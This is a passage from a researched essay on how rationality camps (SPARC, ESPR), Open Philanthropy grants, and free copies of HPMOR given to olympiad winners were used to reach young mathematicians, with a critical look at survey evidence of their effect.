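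### What the students learned

One of the organisers later recalled that they had made up the first year's courses from things they wished they had known in high school, with some borrowing from CFAR's workshops. About half of the first camp was on the kind of rationality discussed on LessWrong, and the other half on the technical foundations of probabilistic reasoning. When Critch was preparing for 2013, he expected to keep three teaching aims from the year before:

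- **Mathematical tools for large decisions:** basic machine learning, for example, and ways to judge a public policy or compare charities.
- **Noticing cognitive biases:** in other people's decisions and in the students' own, such as the choice of a career.
- **Productivity and social skills:** managing one's work and talking comfortably to strangers, so that students could join teams working on important problems.

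Chen describes the camp from a student's perspective in *Things SPARC*. He attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. Besides technical subjects like Bayes' theorem, the camp had classes on posture and on working out why one avoids exercise. He learned to climb trees to expand his comfort zone. He estimated that a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from SPARC, including the ability to tell 90 per cent confidence from 70 per cent. He also became more willing to take unconventional paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the IMO. In 2018 he added a warning that both he and the camp had changed a lot since he wrote the piece.

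Very little of this prepared students for MIRI's research, which relied heavily on mathematical logic. Probability was the main overlap. A student who understood it well would find logical uncertainty easier to follow, but that knowledge would prepare them equally well for medicine or finance.

The organisers thought that these students needed other skills more than they needed extra mathematics. Critch, in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, argued that mathematically gifted young people often compartmentalise their analytical skills and never gain the confidence to apply them to their own lives or to the world. Zhang, who became SPARC's director, told Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, that many of his students were weak at social skills and productive argument, so he taught classes on these and sometimes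 led improvisation games. He and his colleagues also invited some excellent writers and original thinkers, and found that they brought something the olympiad students lacked.

MIRI had planned the camp partly to find young mathematicians, and for that purpose whom the students met mattered more than what they studied. The camp's design suggests that it was not meant to train future logicians, though some organisers may have hoped that a few students would later end up at MIRI.

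### How AI entered the programme

AI became a regular subject only after a funder paid for it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, chose SPARC for a grant of $88,050. Elon Musk provided most of the money for that round of grants. In a project summary included in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Steinhardt proposed a camp for "extraordinarily gifted" students, such as IMO competitors. Many of the classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would cover AI's effects on society. The camp would also help students choose careers in which they could do a lot of good, with AI safety research as "a primary consideration".

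Steinhardt argued that AI's effect on society depends partly on what sort of people develop it, so the next generation of AI researchers should be thoughtful and conscious of safety. Christiano (2017) argued in *SPARC*, a set of slides, that the organisers could identify high-school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. Explicit discussion of the ethics and impact of AI was a recent addition.

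Steinhardt and Christiano's argument is quite different from Muehlhauser's hope that a few mathematicians would invent a new theory. It could hold even if no student ever worked on AI safety, as long as some became influential in AI and behaved better than they otherwise would have. It depends on whether a camp can make someone more thoughtful in a lasting way. By Christiano's figures, SPARC had 30 hours of class in 12 days, though the organisers thought conversations outside class often mattered more.

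Davey reports that students had more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt taught machine learning and how to use TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught a class on optimisation. The technical classes covered the methods that most AI researchers used, and none of the class titles Davey lists appears related to MIRI's mathematics. Zhang said that the instructors did not push students towards AI, and that SPARC wanted its students to become leaders in whatever field they chose, including medicine and law.

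### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The camps' largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a strong interest in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Between 2016 and 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.5 million for SPARC and its European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), originally called EuroSPARC.

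| Date | Camp | Amount | Hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 over two years | Awareness of effective altruism and of risks from advanced AI |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC | $120,000 for a pilot | A European camp modelled on SPARC |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 over two years | Students directed to problems of high impact |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 over two years | Awareness of effective altruism and the issues important to it |
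| After ESPR left CFAR | ESPR | $510,000 over two years | A larger community working to reduce global catastrophic risks |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 over two years | Projects related to effective altruism and longtermism |

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now. None of these aims involves formal research. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* explains the first grant most fully. The funder expected the camp to broaden the horizons of students with "extremely high potential" and perhaps lead them to do more good. Mathematical talent was a sign of that potential, and the students could apply it to any important problem.

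The grant also paid for administrative help. SPARC had no full-time staff of its own, and of the five main people running it, only Salamon was paid, mostly for her other work at CFAR. Christiano and Steinhardt were spending time on travel arrangements and fundraising that the funder thought they could use better elsewhere. The money covered half the salary of a logistics manager, as well as events for former students and a financial reserve. SPARC had spent about $90,000 in all of 2015, less than the $137,000 it was granted for 2016.

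Open Philanthropy said it was hard to assess SPARC's achievements because the programme was young and its students were still in high school when they attended, though those from 2012 were by then old enough to be at university. It relied instead on its high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' records, which clearly showed unusual talent. This is good evidence that SPARC could attract gifted teenagers, but much weaker evidence that the camp changed what they did later, because such students would probably have done well without it.

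Open Philanthropy's main worry was that CFAR would manage the new employee. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which covers a larger grant to CFAR in the same year, the funder judged CFAR's management and operations to be below its usual standards and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. It made the grant anyway, partly because it thought CFAR's shortage of money was one cause of the problem. Two years later, Open Philanthropy reported that CFAR had largely met its targets for improvement.

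When Open Philanthropy renewed SPARC's funding in 2018, it gave a much shorter explanation, which repeated its hopes for the students and referred readers to its reasons from 2016 but reported no results. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* is equally brief and argues mainly that the camp "could encourage" students to work on projects related to effective altruism and longtermism. The annual amount rose from about $150,000 in 2016 to $350,000 in 2022, but the published reasons for funding the camp were still based on what its students might do.

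### The European camp

The larger grant to CFAR included $120,000 for EuroSPARC in 2016, an eight-day pilot with ten instructors and about 20 mathematically gifted students. That is about $6,000 per student, or $750 per student-day. SPARC's 2015 budget would come to about $250 per student-day if that year's camp had 30 students for 12 days, the numbers Christiano later gave. EuroSPARC cost more partly because it paid its instructors, whereas most of SPARC's were volunteers. Its budget also covered travel and allowed for unexpected costs.

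The camp took the name ESPR in 2017. Open Philanthropy then supported a two-week version for about 40 students aged 16 to 19, with a curriculum usually connected to science, technology or mathematics. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, a new Czech organisation took over in 2019, and the same team now runs several camps a year in Europe and Asia under the name FABRIC. Open Philanthropy continued to fund ESPR for a time after the camp separated from CFAR, but the camp's funding now comes from Carina Initiatives.

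Davey called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", but the camp's own accounts don't fit this description very well. ESPR's published example day has classes on Bayes' theorem, misleading statistics, the obstacles to ambitious goals, and manipulative rhetoric. It has no class on AI, although ESPR does teach the subject. FABRIC has since created a separate, more technical camp for students who want to concentrate on AI.

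In *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo apply by June 12th*, ESPR's organisers list mathematical logic as a subject alongside game theory, cryptography, AI safety and cognitive science. Löb's theorem, on which much of MIRI's early work depended, is an example of something students might present to each other in the afternoon, along with Ultimate Frisbee and swing dancing. This suggests that interest in this kind of mathematics had spread through the community around MIRI and CFAR, and that the camp didn't need to schedule it. But these descriptions are recent, so they don't show that the interest was independent of MIRI's published work.

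### SPARC in 2026

SPARC has run every year since 2012 and is now an independent nonprofit. Its 2026 camp ran from 22 July to 1 August at California State University, East Bay. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where people seek donations for projects, the organisers described a programme for about 30 students of mathematics and science. Three of that year's students had competed at the IMO. That is about one in ten, a large share given that a country can send only six contestants a year.

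The camp costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year. For 30 students and 11 days, that is:

| Annual cost | Per student | Per student-day |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | about $3,330 | about $300 |
| $150,000 | $5,000 | about $450 |

Even the higher figure is less than half of what SPARC received each year from the 2022 grant. The difference may have paid for things other than the camp, as some of the 2016 grant did.

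The main sponsors are now quantitative trading firms, which use mathematics and computers to trade in financial markets. They gave $120,000, enough to cover at least 80 per cent of the year's costs. The organisers did not want to depend on them alone, and asked for donations to support students' own projects. Earlier students built a zip line to carry food between two buildings and what the organisers call the largest origami dragon in the world.

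Trading firms have an interest in meeting mathematically gifted teenagers who can estimate quickly and judge probabilities well. A former trader teaches SPARC's class on markets, and the staff include an employee of a trading firm. The skills that attracted funders worried about the future of humanity are therefore also valuable to businesses with ordinary aims, which makes it harder to see SPARC's curriculum as a product of any particular theory of AI alignment.

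AI safety has a firmer place at SPARC than it had in 2012. The teachers of its AI safety classes have worked at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, or at BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. Some students arrive already interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. SPARC also offers classes on topology and type theory, which are more abstract than most of the early classes, but it teaches them alongside statistics and other science. The examples in SPARC's *Student life* are still mostly about biases, forecasting, estimation and negotiation.

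SPARC continued to look for olympiad students after MIRI had changed both its research and its recruiting. The camp would probably have changed more if a single cause had controlled both the recruiting and the research. But by then it had its own staff and funders, who valued mathematical talent for reasons that did not depend on MIRI's agenda.

### What became of the students

The first students were too young to have made early alignment research formal. Someone who was 17 at the first camp was about 19 when MIRI began setting out its agent foundations agenda in 2014, and 21 when *Logical Induction* appeared. A student who took the usual route through university would not have finished a PhD until about 2020. CFAR (2017) published accounts of how five of MIRI's researchers and associates came to work there, and traced its influence on them to its workshops for adults and the MIRI Summer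 Fellows Program. All five were already adults when they attended.

The camps' supporters gave encouraging but vague reports about former students. In a fundraising appeal, Critch wrote that SPARC was "actually working" because some former students had formed or joined groups on effective altruism and the future of humanity at MIT and Harvard. Davey mentioned a few with an interest in AI who had founded AlphaSheets, which made spreadsheet software for finance, and others who were leading a shared house for programmers. Ofer Grossman had returned to SPARC as a staff member. Neither Critch nor Davey named a former student who had gone into AI safety research. Zhang compared the groups his students were forming to "a bunch of little sparks" and did not claim to know what would come of them.

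ESPR and its sister camps have almost 400 alumni, most of them still at university or younger. According to ESPR, some are doing research on AI, while others compose music, start companies or prove theorems. ESPR does not give numbers for any of these groups or distinguish AI safety research from other AI research.

Even a complete list of alumni careers would not show how much difference the camps made, because many gifted mathematics students went into AI in these years without attending one. Those who accepted a place at a rationality camp may also have already been more interested in AI. A better test would compare attendees with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy planned to follow up its 2016 grant to SPARC with five questions about the new logistics manager and the camp's corporate fundraising, but none about what the students went on to do.

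## Harry Potter fan fiction as a gift to olympiad winners

SPARC takes about 30 students a year, while a book can reach many more olympiad contestants for much less money. Volunteers close to MIRI and CFAR therefore tried to give printed copies of HPMOR to successful contestants. There were two separate projects, which are easy to confuse because both involved Russian effective altruists called Mikhail.

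| | Mikhail Yagudin's proposal | Mikhail Samin's edition |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Early 2019 | Crowdfunding in July 2018, gifts to winners from December 2022 |
| Money | $28,000 from a private donor | About $175,000 from 7,278 backers |
| Books | Four hardcover volumes | Three hardcover volumes, in Russian |
| Olympiad students | About 650 planned, at EGMO 2019 and IMO 2020 | About 1,500 by January 2025, from Russian and international contests |
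| How students got a copy | As a prize from the organisers | By asking for one |

### How the novel recruited people before the gifts

HPMOR was useful to MIRI and CFAR long before anyone gave away printed copies. Yudkowsky published its 122 chapters, more than 660,000 words in all, over five years, so readers kept coming back, and he used it to ask them for donations to CFAR. It is harder to establish whether his notices to readers also brought people to the workshops, because MIRI's lists of participants include their affiliations but not how they first heard of the institute.

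In a 2012 book, James D. Miller, an economist who had donated to the institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy". He thought its lessons on rationality could overcome readers' scepticism about Yudkowsky's stranger-sounding views on AI. Miller agreed with Yudkowsky but found it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that more rational people would also agree. Yudkowsky, however, said the plot came to him while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, and that if he had to justify the choice afterwards, he would mention the many readers who already knew the setting.

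MIRI and CFAR do not appear to have handed out the novel at olympiads themselves. CFAR apparently gave people at its workshops a booklet of the first 17 chapters, though the person who mentioned this had never attended a workshop. In 2019 a funder mentioned in passing that SPARC "also works to give books like HPMOR to similar populations", but did not say when it had done so or how many copies it had given.

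### The 2019 proposal

Yagudin asked the organisers of EGMO 2019 in Kyiv and IMO 2020, planned for St Petersburg, whether they would like copies of HPMOR as prizes if he could find a sponsor. Both groups agreed orally. He then applied for the money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's managers choose the projects, but in 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, had to approve each payment.

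The application described the books as a way for effective altruists or rationalists to "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students, roughly 200 at EGMO and 450 at the IMO. Yagudin also hoped to include a CFAR leaflet on effective altruism and rationality.

Dividing $28,000 by 650 students gives about $43 each, which Yagudin called an upper limit. He expected the EGMO sets to cost $34 to $40 each, and the IMO sets to cost less because he would order more.

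It was not entirely clear who would receive the books. The application referred to medallists, and a later clarification wrongly described all 650 participants as medallists. According to EGMO, 196 girls competed in Kyiv and 112 won medals. IMO 2020 eventually had 616 contestants and awarded 316 medals. At $43 a set, the books would have cost about $34,900 for all 812 contestants, which is more than the grant, and about $18,400 for the 428 medallists.

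### Habryka's case for the grant

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who worked on LessWrong, wrote the public argument for the project in the fund's *April 2019* (2019). The report covers a round of grants that also included $150,000 for CFAR and $50,000 for MIRI. Habryka was close to the organisations that stood to benefit, and was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR was handling LessWrong's administration at the time. He disclosed this when discussing CFAR's grant.

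He divided the case into three questions: how the novel affects its readers, whether olympiad winners are a good audience for it, and whether the team could deliver the books.

Habryka's main evidence for the novel's effects was that many of the leading people in his community had joined because of HPMOR and credited it with much of their approach to working on the long-term future. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the fund's managers. This shows that the novel can have a large effect on a few readers, but not how often it does, because Habryka was counting people who had joined, and hundreds of thousands of others had read the book. Some of those who joined might have found the community another way, since people who enjoy a long novel about scientific reasoning are likely to enjoy LessWrong.

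Habryka also explained how he thought the novel teaches. Readers follow the thoughts of characters who form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis if the prediction fails. Real findings, such as those on cognitive biases, affect events in the story instead of reading like added lectures. Yudkowsky wrote the plot so that readers could work out the ending in advance, and many tried to, using the characters' methods. Habryka thought this taught people to treat the world as something they could understand. The characters also care about humanity's future and act on that concern.

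His second argument was that olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. Contestants are also young enough to change their plans, since most have not yet chosen a university. He had been to several SPARC events and found the students altruistic and ambitious. But SPARC selects students partly for these qualities, and the students choose to attend, so they may not be typical of olympiad contestants.

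Habryka called the team the weakest part of the case. He did not know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the Russian printing of HPMOR, who had both run similar projects. Samin, who led the Russian printing, later said there had been no such coordination. Both men may have been sincere, because about 200 people had helped with Samin's campaign and Yagudin could have been in touch with one of them. But if Samin is right, Habryka had less reason to trust the team than he thought.

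The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor paid for the project before CEA had decided whether to do so. The fund therefore did not buy the books. It lists the grant among the recommendations that CEA did not approve, although CEA had not rejected it either.

### The objections

The grant was one of the most disputed in the round. One critic saw no evidence that $28,000 worth of HPMOR was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, or even the best way to interest olympiad students in it, and argued that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing and might work better. Habryka replied that funders should support whatever they think will do the most good, even if they can't convey all their reasons to outsiders, and then explain as much as they can. His explanation of this grant was one of the three longest he wrote for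 the round.

This is a reasonable defence of taking risks with a small sum, but it does not answer the critic's point about alternatives. The project could have produced some evidence with little extra effort, for instance by giving the novel at one contest and something else at another, then asking both groups a year later what they had read. Yagudin told commenters that there was too little time to try different versions at EGMO, which opened on 7 April, 17 days after the official payout date for that round of grants. He planned to take their suggestions into account for the IMO.

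The same critic asked why anyone would choose a fantasy novel over cheaper and more relevant books about effective altruism, such as Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. The main answer was that the organisers Yagudin had contacted had read HPMOR and were happy to award it, and he doubted that they would accept the other books. Habryka added that students would probably see those books as recruiting material. He denied that the purpose was to bring winners into the movement, and said it would be wrong to try to persuade high-school students to join. He wanted the winners to think better and to think about the long-term future.

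Yagudin's application does not fit this denial very well. He wrote in it of first contact between the students and two communities, and he told the critic that the leaflet, SPARC and ESPR would make up for the novel's lack of material on effective altruism. The funder and Yagudin seem to have wanted somewhat different things from the books.

Another doubt was whether people who had just done well at an olympiad needed lessons in reasoning. Habryka was confident that they did, partly because he had taken part in SPARC events that tried to teach reasoning skills to olympiad students. He also thought that improving the judgement of the very best people would be especially valuable because they contribute far more than others. Another supporter said that many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics to a practical problem. The distinction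 between mathematical skill and good judgement is sensible, and SPARC's founders had drawn it too, but neither man had evidence that reading a novel improves judgement.

Several people who liked the idea worried about the size of the gift. The novel is about 2,000 pages long, and one commenter estimated that a set would weigh about 2 kilograms and thought it would be a nuisance to anyone who had not asked for it. Others suggested a booklet of the opening chapters, or the first volume with an offer to send the rest. Habryka thought the choice was close but favoured a full set, because it would feel more like a prize and be easier to lend. He had lent his printed copy to at least five people, and perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had only sent a link.

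The critic also feared for effective altruism's reputation, writing that a newcomer who saw the grant would doubt that the movement relied on evidence at all. He was also troubled that Yagudin seemed to have promised books before having any money. Yagudin replied that he had promised nothing, because the offer depended on finding a sponsor. He had also avoided approaching the organisers as an effective altruist because he knew of the risk to the movement's reputation. This may have protected the movement if the gift went badly, but it also meant the organisers might not know who was behind the gift.

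### Why mathematics contests

A commenter asked why the fund was not giving books to winners of science or engineering contests. Habryka had considered it and gave three reasons for starting with mathematics. SPARC and ESPR already existed for students who wanted to go further. He believed the mathematics olympiads had the largest community and tended to attract the best people. He also thought mathematical skill was a better sign of general intelligence than other skills, and more relevant to "technical problems around AI Alignment".

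Another participant supported him by citing a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal than people with PhDs from the ten best American mathematics departments. The finding covers only gold medallists and their success in pure mathematics, so it is weak evidence about who would be good at making AI safe.

Habryka's last reason resembles Muehlhauser's in 2012, when MIRI wanted young mathematicians because it expected to need new mathematics. By 2019 MIRI was also looking for programmers, but people around it still saw olympiad winners as likely alignment researchers. Their view of what the research required still influenced whom they tried to reach, though it was now only one of several reasons.

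### Whether the students received the books

It is unclear how many sets, if any, reached contestants. EGMO 2019 took place in Kyiv as planned, which left little time to print and ship about 200 sets of four volumes. Yagudin was still discussing the cost of printing on demand, so he was evidently preparing to print them.

The pandemic upset the plans for the IMO, which was to receive more than two-thirds of the books. The organisers first postponed the 2020 contest from July to September and then held it remotely, according to IMO 2020's website, *61st International Mathematical Olympiad Saint-Petersburg Russia* (2020). Contestants sat the papers at an exam centre in their own country, while invigilators in Russia watched by webcam. Samin later wrote that Yagudin's team should have returned most of the money, and mistakenly said that the contest had been cancelled.

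But there was no gathering in St Petersburg at which to hand out heavy books. Posting them was possible in principle, and the organisers promised in IMO 2020's *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards* (2020) to mail winners of that special award a commemorative book about the city. Sending four volumes to more than 600 students in 105 countries would have been far more expensive. Samin put the cost of posting his own three-volume edition abroad at $40 to $100, at least as much as Yagudin's whole budget for each student.

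Later evaluation has not shown whether giving novels to olympiad students works. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for public traces of the projects in two of the fund's rounds, including this one. He judged 11 of 23 grants to have been at least as successful as expected, and found very little information on six. He published only two individual assessments, neither of them about the books, because he did not want to embarrass people whose risky projects had failed.

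### The Russian edition

Samin's project was much larger, and it started as a printing campaign for fans. In July 2018 he and his helpers asked the public for about 1.1 million roubles (some $17,000) to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation, and they raised it within 30 hours. By the end of September, when the campaign closed, it had raised 11.4 million roubles, and for a day it was the biggest crowdfunding project Russia had seen. Yudkowsky wrote an introduction for the edition. A commercial publisher had also wanted to publish the novel, but J. K. Rowling and her agents refused permission, so Samin could not sell his copies.

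Samin printed 21,000 sets, and the campaign had raised a little over $8 per set. Backers received about 11,000. Some copies went to libraries, and to schools as prizes for olympiad winners. In December 2022 he began sending sets directly to winners who asked for them. Soon afterwards, in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he asked other effective altruists how best to use the 8,000 or 9,000 he had left.

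He was in a hurry because Russia had just passed a law against mentioning LGBTQ people in books, and he did not know whether the novel would remain legal. The war had also made fundraising harder. Russian residents could not send money abroad, so he could not offer books in return for donations to foreign charities.

Samin planned for the olympiad winners to read the novel, lend it to friends and pick up some of the attitudes of effective altruists. He would then email them about careers and particular problems such as AI. He based the plan on the experience of Russian effective altruists, most of whom, he said, had come to the movement through HPMOR and then Yudkowsky's essays. Like Habryka's evidence, his evidence leaves out readers who did not join.

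Students could also ask for books that dealt with AI directly. About 250 of the first 400 winners requested a Russian edition of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI could be dangerous. That suggests some interest in the subject, although the book was free. Samin later also offered *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

By January 2025 he had distributed about 15,000 sets and had about 6,000 left. More than 2,100 had gone to public libraries, and about 1,500 to people who had won olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry. Over 60 of these winners, or about 4 per cent, had medals from the IMO or from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Most had done well in other contests, many of them national.

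Delivery cost around $5 a set, or about $7,500 for all the olympiad winners. The books were already printed, so this is not comparable with Yagudin's $43. Including the $8 from the crowdfunding, reaching a student in Russia cost about $13, roughly a third of what Yagudin had budgeted. Samin had promised to spend at least as much on books and delivery as the campaign received. When that money ran out, he and his colleagues added about 2.2 million roubles of their own.

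Almost none of the planned follow-up took place. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, appealed for a Russian speaker who understood the risks of AI to contact the more promising medallists. He thought this would be a better use of most researchers' time than the technical work they would otherwise do, but he and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were too busy to do it. The only message sent was an email to those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and "a couple of them became fellows".

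One reader mistook the appeal for a report on the 2019 grant and complained that somebody had spent $28,000 of charitable money on fan fiction and then ignored the recipients. Samin answered that the grant had nothing to do with him or his books, and that effective altruist funders had paid for none of the printing. The complaint about follow-up was still fair, because for two years the project had carried out only the first part of a plan that depended on later contact. Its results therefore cannot show whether the plan would have worked. Medallists who joined the discussion disagreed about whether the plan was worth trying.

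### Approaching students who are still at school

Many olympiad contestants are under 18, and both projects hoped to influence what they did with their lives. Habryka wrote that anyone who tries to change the course of a young person's life should respect that person's autonomy and avoid exposing them to social pressures they may not have learned to cope with. He was reassured that Yagudin was working through the organisers of the IMO and EGMO, because he expected them to have rules for contact with students and long experience of protecting minors.

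That is a real safeguard, because the organisers could refuse the gift and the students would not have to deal with a stranger. But it depends on the organisers knowing what they are agreeing to. They knew the novel, but Yagudin had not approached them as an effective altruist, and they may not have realised that he saw the gift as a first contact with a movement. The leaflet would have made this clearer if they had seen it before agreeing.

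Samin's students had explicitly asked for the book, so nobody received one unexpectedly as part of a prize. But his team dealt with them directly, without the intermediary that had reassured Habryka. When a commenter on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, the LessWrong version of his appeal, suggested working through existing Russian institutions for gifted students, Samin said it was better to give the books to the students themselves, "because then we get to have their contact details". A teenager who fills in a form for a free novel may not expect a stranger to propose a call about human extinction two years later.

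Another commenter on the same post said the plan "screams 'cult tactic'", and asked whether effective altruism was meant to find valuable people or valuable projects. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what he thought was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose. Telling people about a problem and letting them decide is ordinary persuasion. Whether it stays that way with teenagers depends on how the follow-up is done, and there was hardly any to judge.

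### The novel and the mathematical agenda

Both giveaways came too late to influence the agenda that MIRI had written by 2015, or *Logical Induction* a year later. The online text could have influenced who came to the early workshops, because Yudkowsky had been publishing chapters for more than two and a half years when MIRI held its first research workshop. It is much less likely to have supplied the problems they worked on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, for example, were studying the Löbian obstacle before the first chapter appeared.

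The novel also would not have taught anyone to work on such problems. Its lessons are about testing hypotheses, weighing evidence and noticing one's own biases, which are as useful to a biologist as to a logician. If it affected the research, it probably did so by attracting people who liked the way Yudkowsky thought, some of them mathematicians. Since he also framed many of MIRI's early problems, a link between reading the novel and working on them would not be surprising, even if the novel had made nobody's research more formal.

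## What surveys and personal accounts report

Habryka and Samin both believed that HPMOR had brought many people into their community, but they were generalising from people they knew. Surveys can give proportions. They can also help show whether the novel, the camps and the workshops brought people in and, separately, whether they made those people more likely to do formal research. Most of the available answers concern recruitment.

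### How many readers came through the novel

The best early figures are for LessWrong. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) covers 1,195 people who filled in a questionnaire over 23 days, in the year of MIRI's first research workshop. Of these, 262 (22.1 per cent) had come to the site through HPMOR, almost as many as the 265 who had been there since Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. Another 147 had come through a friend.

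Anyone who saw the questionnaire could answer it. The organiser knew people close to the community who had never heard of the questionnaire, and thought the respondents were only a small sample of the community's members. The figures also leave out readers who came from the novel but didn't stay.

Visiting LessWrong was very different from working on AI safety. Only 13.5 per cent of survey respondents thought unfriendly AI was the disaster most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity by 2100, while 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic. At least three-quarters of those who answered a question about donations gave nothing to MIRI or CFAR.

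Of the respondents, 109 (9.2 per cent) worked in mathematics and 344 in practical computing. If the novel had brought in the same share of mathematicians as of other respondents, it would have accounted for roughly 24 of the 109. The published breakdown lists professions and referrals separately, so the real number could be higher or lower. A pool of 24 would have been useful to an institute whose first research workshop had four participants.

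### What people in the field credited

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who were doing longtermist work, or considering it, what had helped them get to that point. Its advisers in areas such as AI safety, biosecurity and community-building recommended people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. As a rough standard, Open Philanthropy suggested that advisers recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person from being barred from the field.

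Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, although Open Philanthropy offered $200 for completing it. Open Philanthropy could see who wrote each reply, and it funded many of the organisations it was asking about. Some of its advisers also worked at those organisations.

For its survey, Open Philanthropy looked mainly for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first report on the survey, that most of the influences it recorded occurred between 2015 and 2018. That period includes the first four years of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and the start of the AIRCS workshops for programmers, but not the workshops of 2012 to 2014, where MIRI met much of its later research team. The survey therefore provides little information about the people who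 first worked on agent foundations.

Respondents began by describing in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked out the four most important factors. They then rated 34 organisations, bodies of work and discussion groups, and named the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
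| Top factors | How often respondents chose something as one of the four most important factors in their lives |
| Mentions | How many respondents brought it up at all in their own words |
| Impact points | Ratings of the 34 items: 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped", 10 for "helped a lot", and the same amounts subtracted for harm |
| Top influences | How often respondents named it as one of the three most helpful items |

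Seven items did well on most of these measures: the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, CEA, FHI, local and university effective altruism groups, and the works of Bostrom, of Yudkowsky and of Singer. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI formed a second tier, scoring high on some measures and much lower on others. MIRI is in neither tier. The summary treats Yudkowsky's works as a single item, so it does not show how much of his influence came from his novel HPMOR and how much from his essays.

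These rankings can make an influence look more common than it was. CFAR came fourth on the unweighted count of top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents chose it. People named such varied factors, including their own families, that one could rank high with only a few mentions.

MIRI's absence from both tiers is also weaker evidence than it looks. When someone credited AIRCS or the summer fellows programme, which MIRI and CFAR ran together, Open Philanthropy usually gave each organisation half the credit. MIRI could therefore get only half the credit even when someone had come for its research. CFAR's cofounder Anna Salamon had recommended the equal split. Open Philanthropy also counted Yudkowsky's writing separately from MIRI, where he worked. Someone who read his essays, attended AIRCS and then joined MIRI might have given MIRI only a small part of the credit.

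The results depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one item as a top factor in their lives but then chose a different one from the list, even though the first was on it. Rose therefore recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

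Open Philanthropy also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to people whose careers its advisers thought more valuable. OpenAI did much better in this version because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Giving someone a useful job influences their career, but it is different from bringing them into the field.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure. It worried that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified, since the results depended on how it had chosen respondents and on when each organisation had been most active. As a result, outsiders cannot compare the successful channels with the less successful ones. The best items received about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, though Open Philanthropy had thought beforehand that a few might be more than 100 times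 as influential as the others.

### Ratings from guests and readers

In 2013, MIRI asked first-time workshop attendees, "How happy are you that you came to the workshop, 0-10?" MIRI reported a median answer of 8.5 but did not say how many people replied. The number must have been small, since only 42 people came that year and several had attended before.

At least half of those who replied were very pleased. A week of mathematics with able people can be enjoyable whether or not it leads to anything, and some attendees may have hoped to be invited back. Little independent research followed the workshops, so a high rating did not mean that someone would continue the work. The rating also leaves out any researchers who stayed away because MIRI's style had put them off.

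Samin collected ratings of HPMOR from the Russian olympiad winners he had sent copies to. In May 2026 he reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* that more than half had rated the books 10 out of 10. His post doesn't include a sample size or response rate. For details, he referred readers to a web page that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate from his data. He warned that the page might be wrong about things other than the data.

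Without those numbers, "over half" could mean more than 750 top scores, if all of the roughly 1,500 winners who had copies by January 2025 answered, or as few as 26, if only 50 did. People who loved such a long book are also more likely to answer questions about it than people who gave up early. The winners had asked for the novel, some of them after reading it, so they were well disposed towards it from the start.

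Samin also has an interest in the result, since he printed the books and has given more than $60,000 to MIRI. Even if his figures are accurate, they measure how much people enjoyed a novel, not whether it changed their careers.

### Personal accounts

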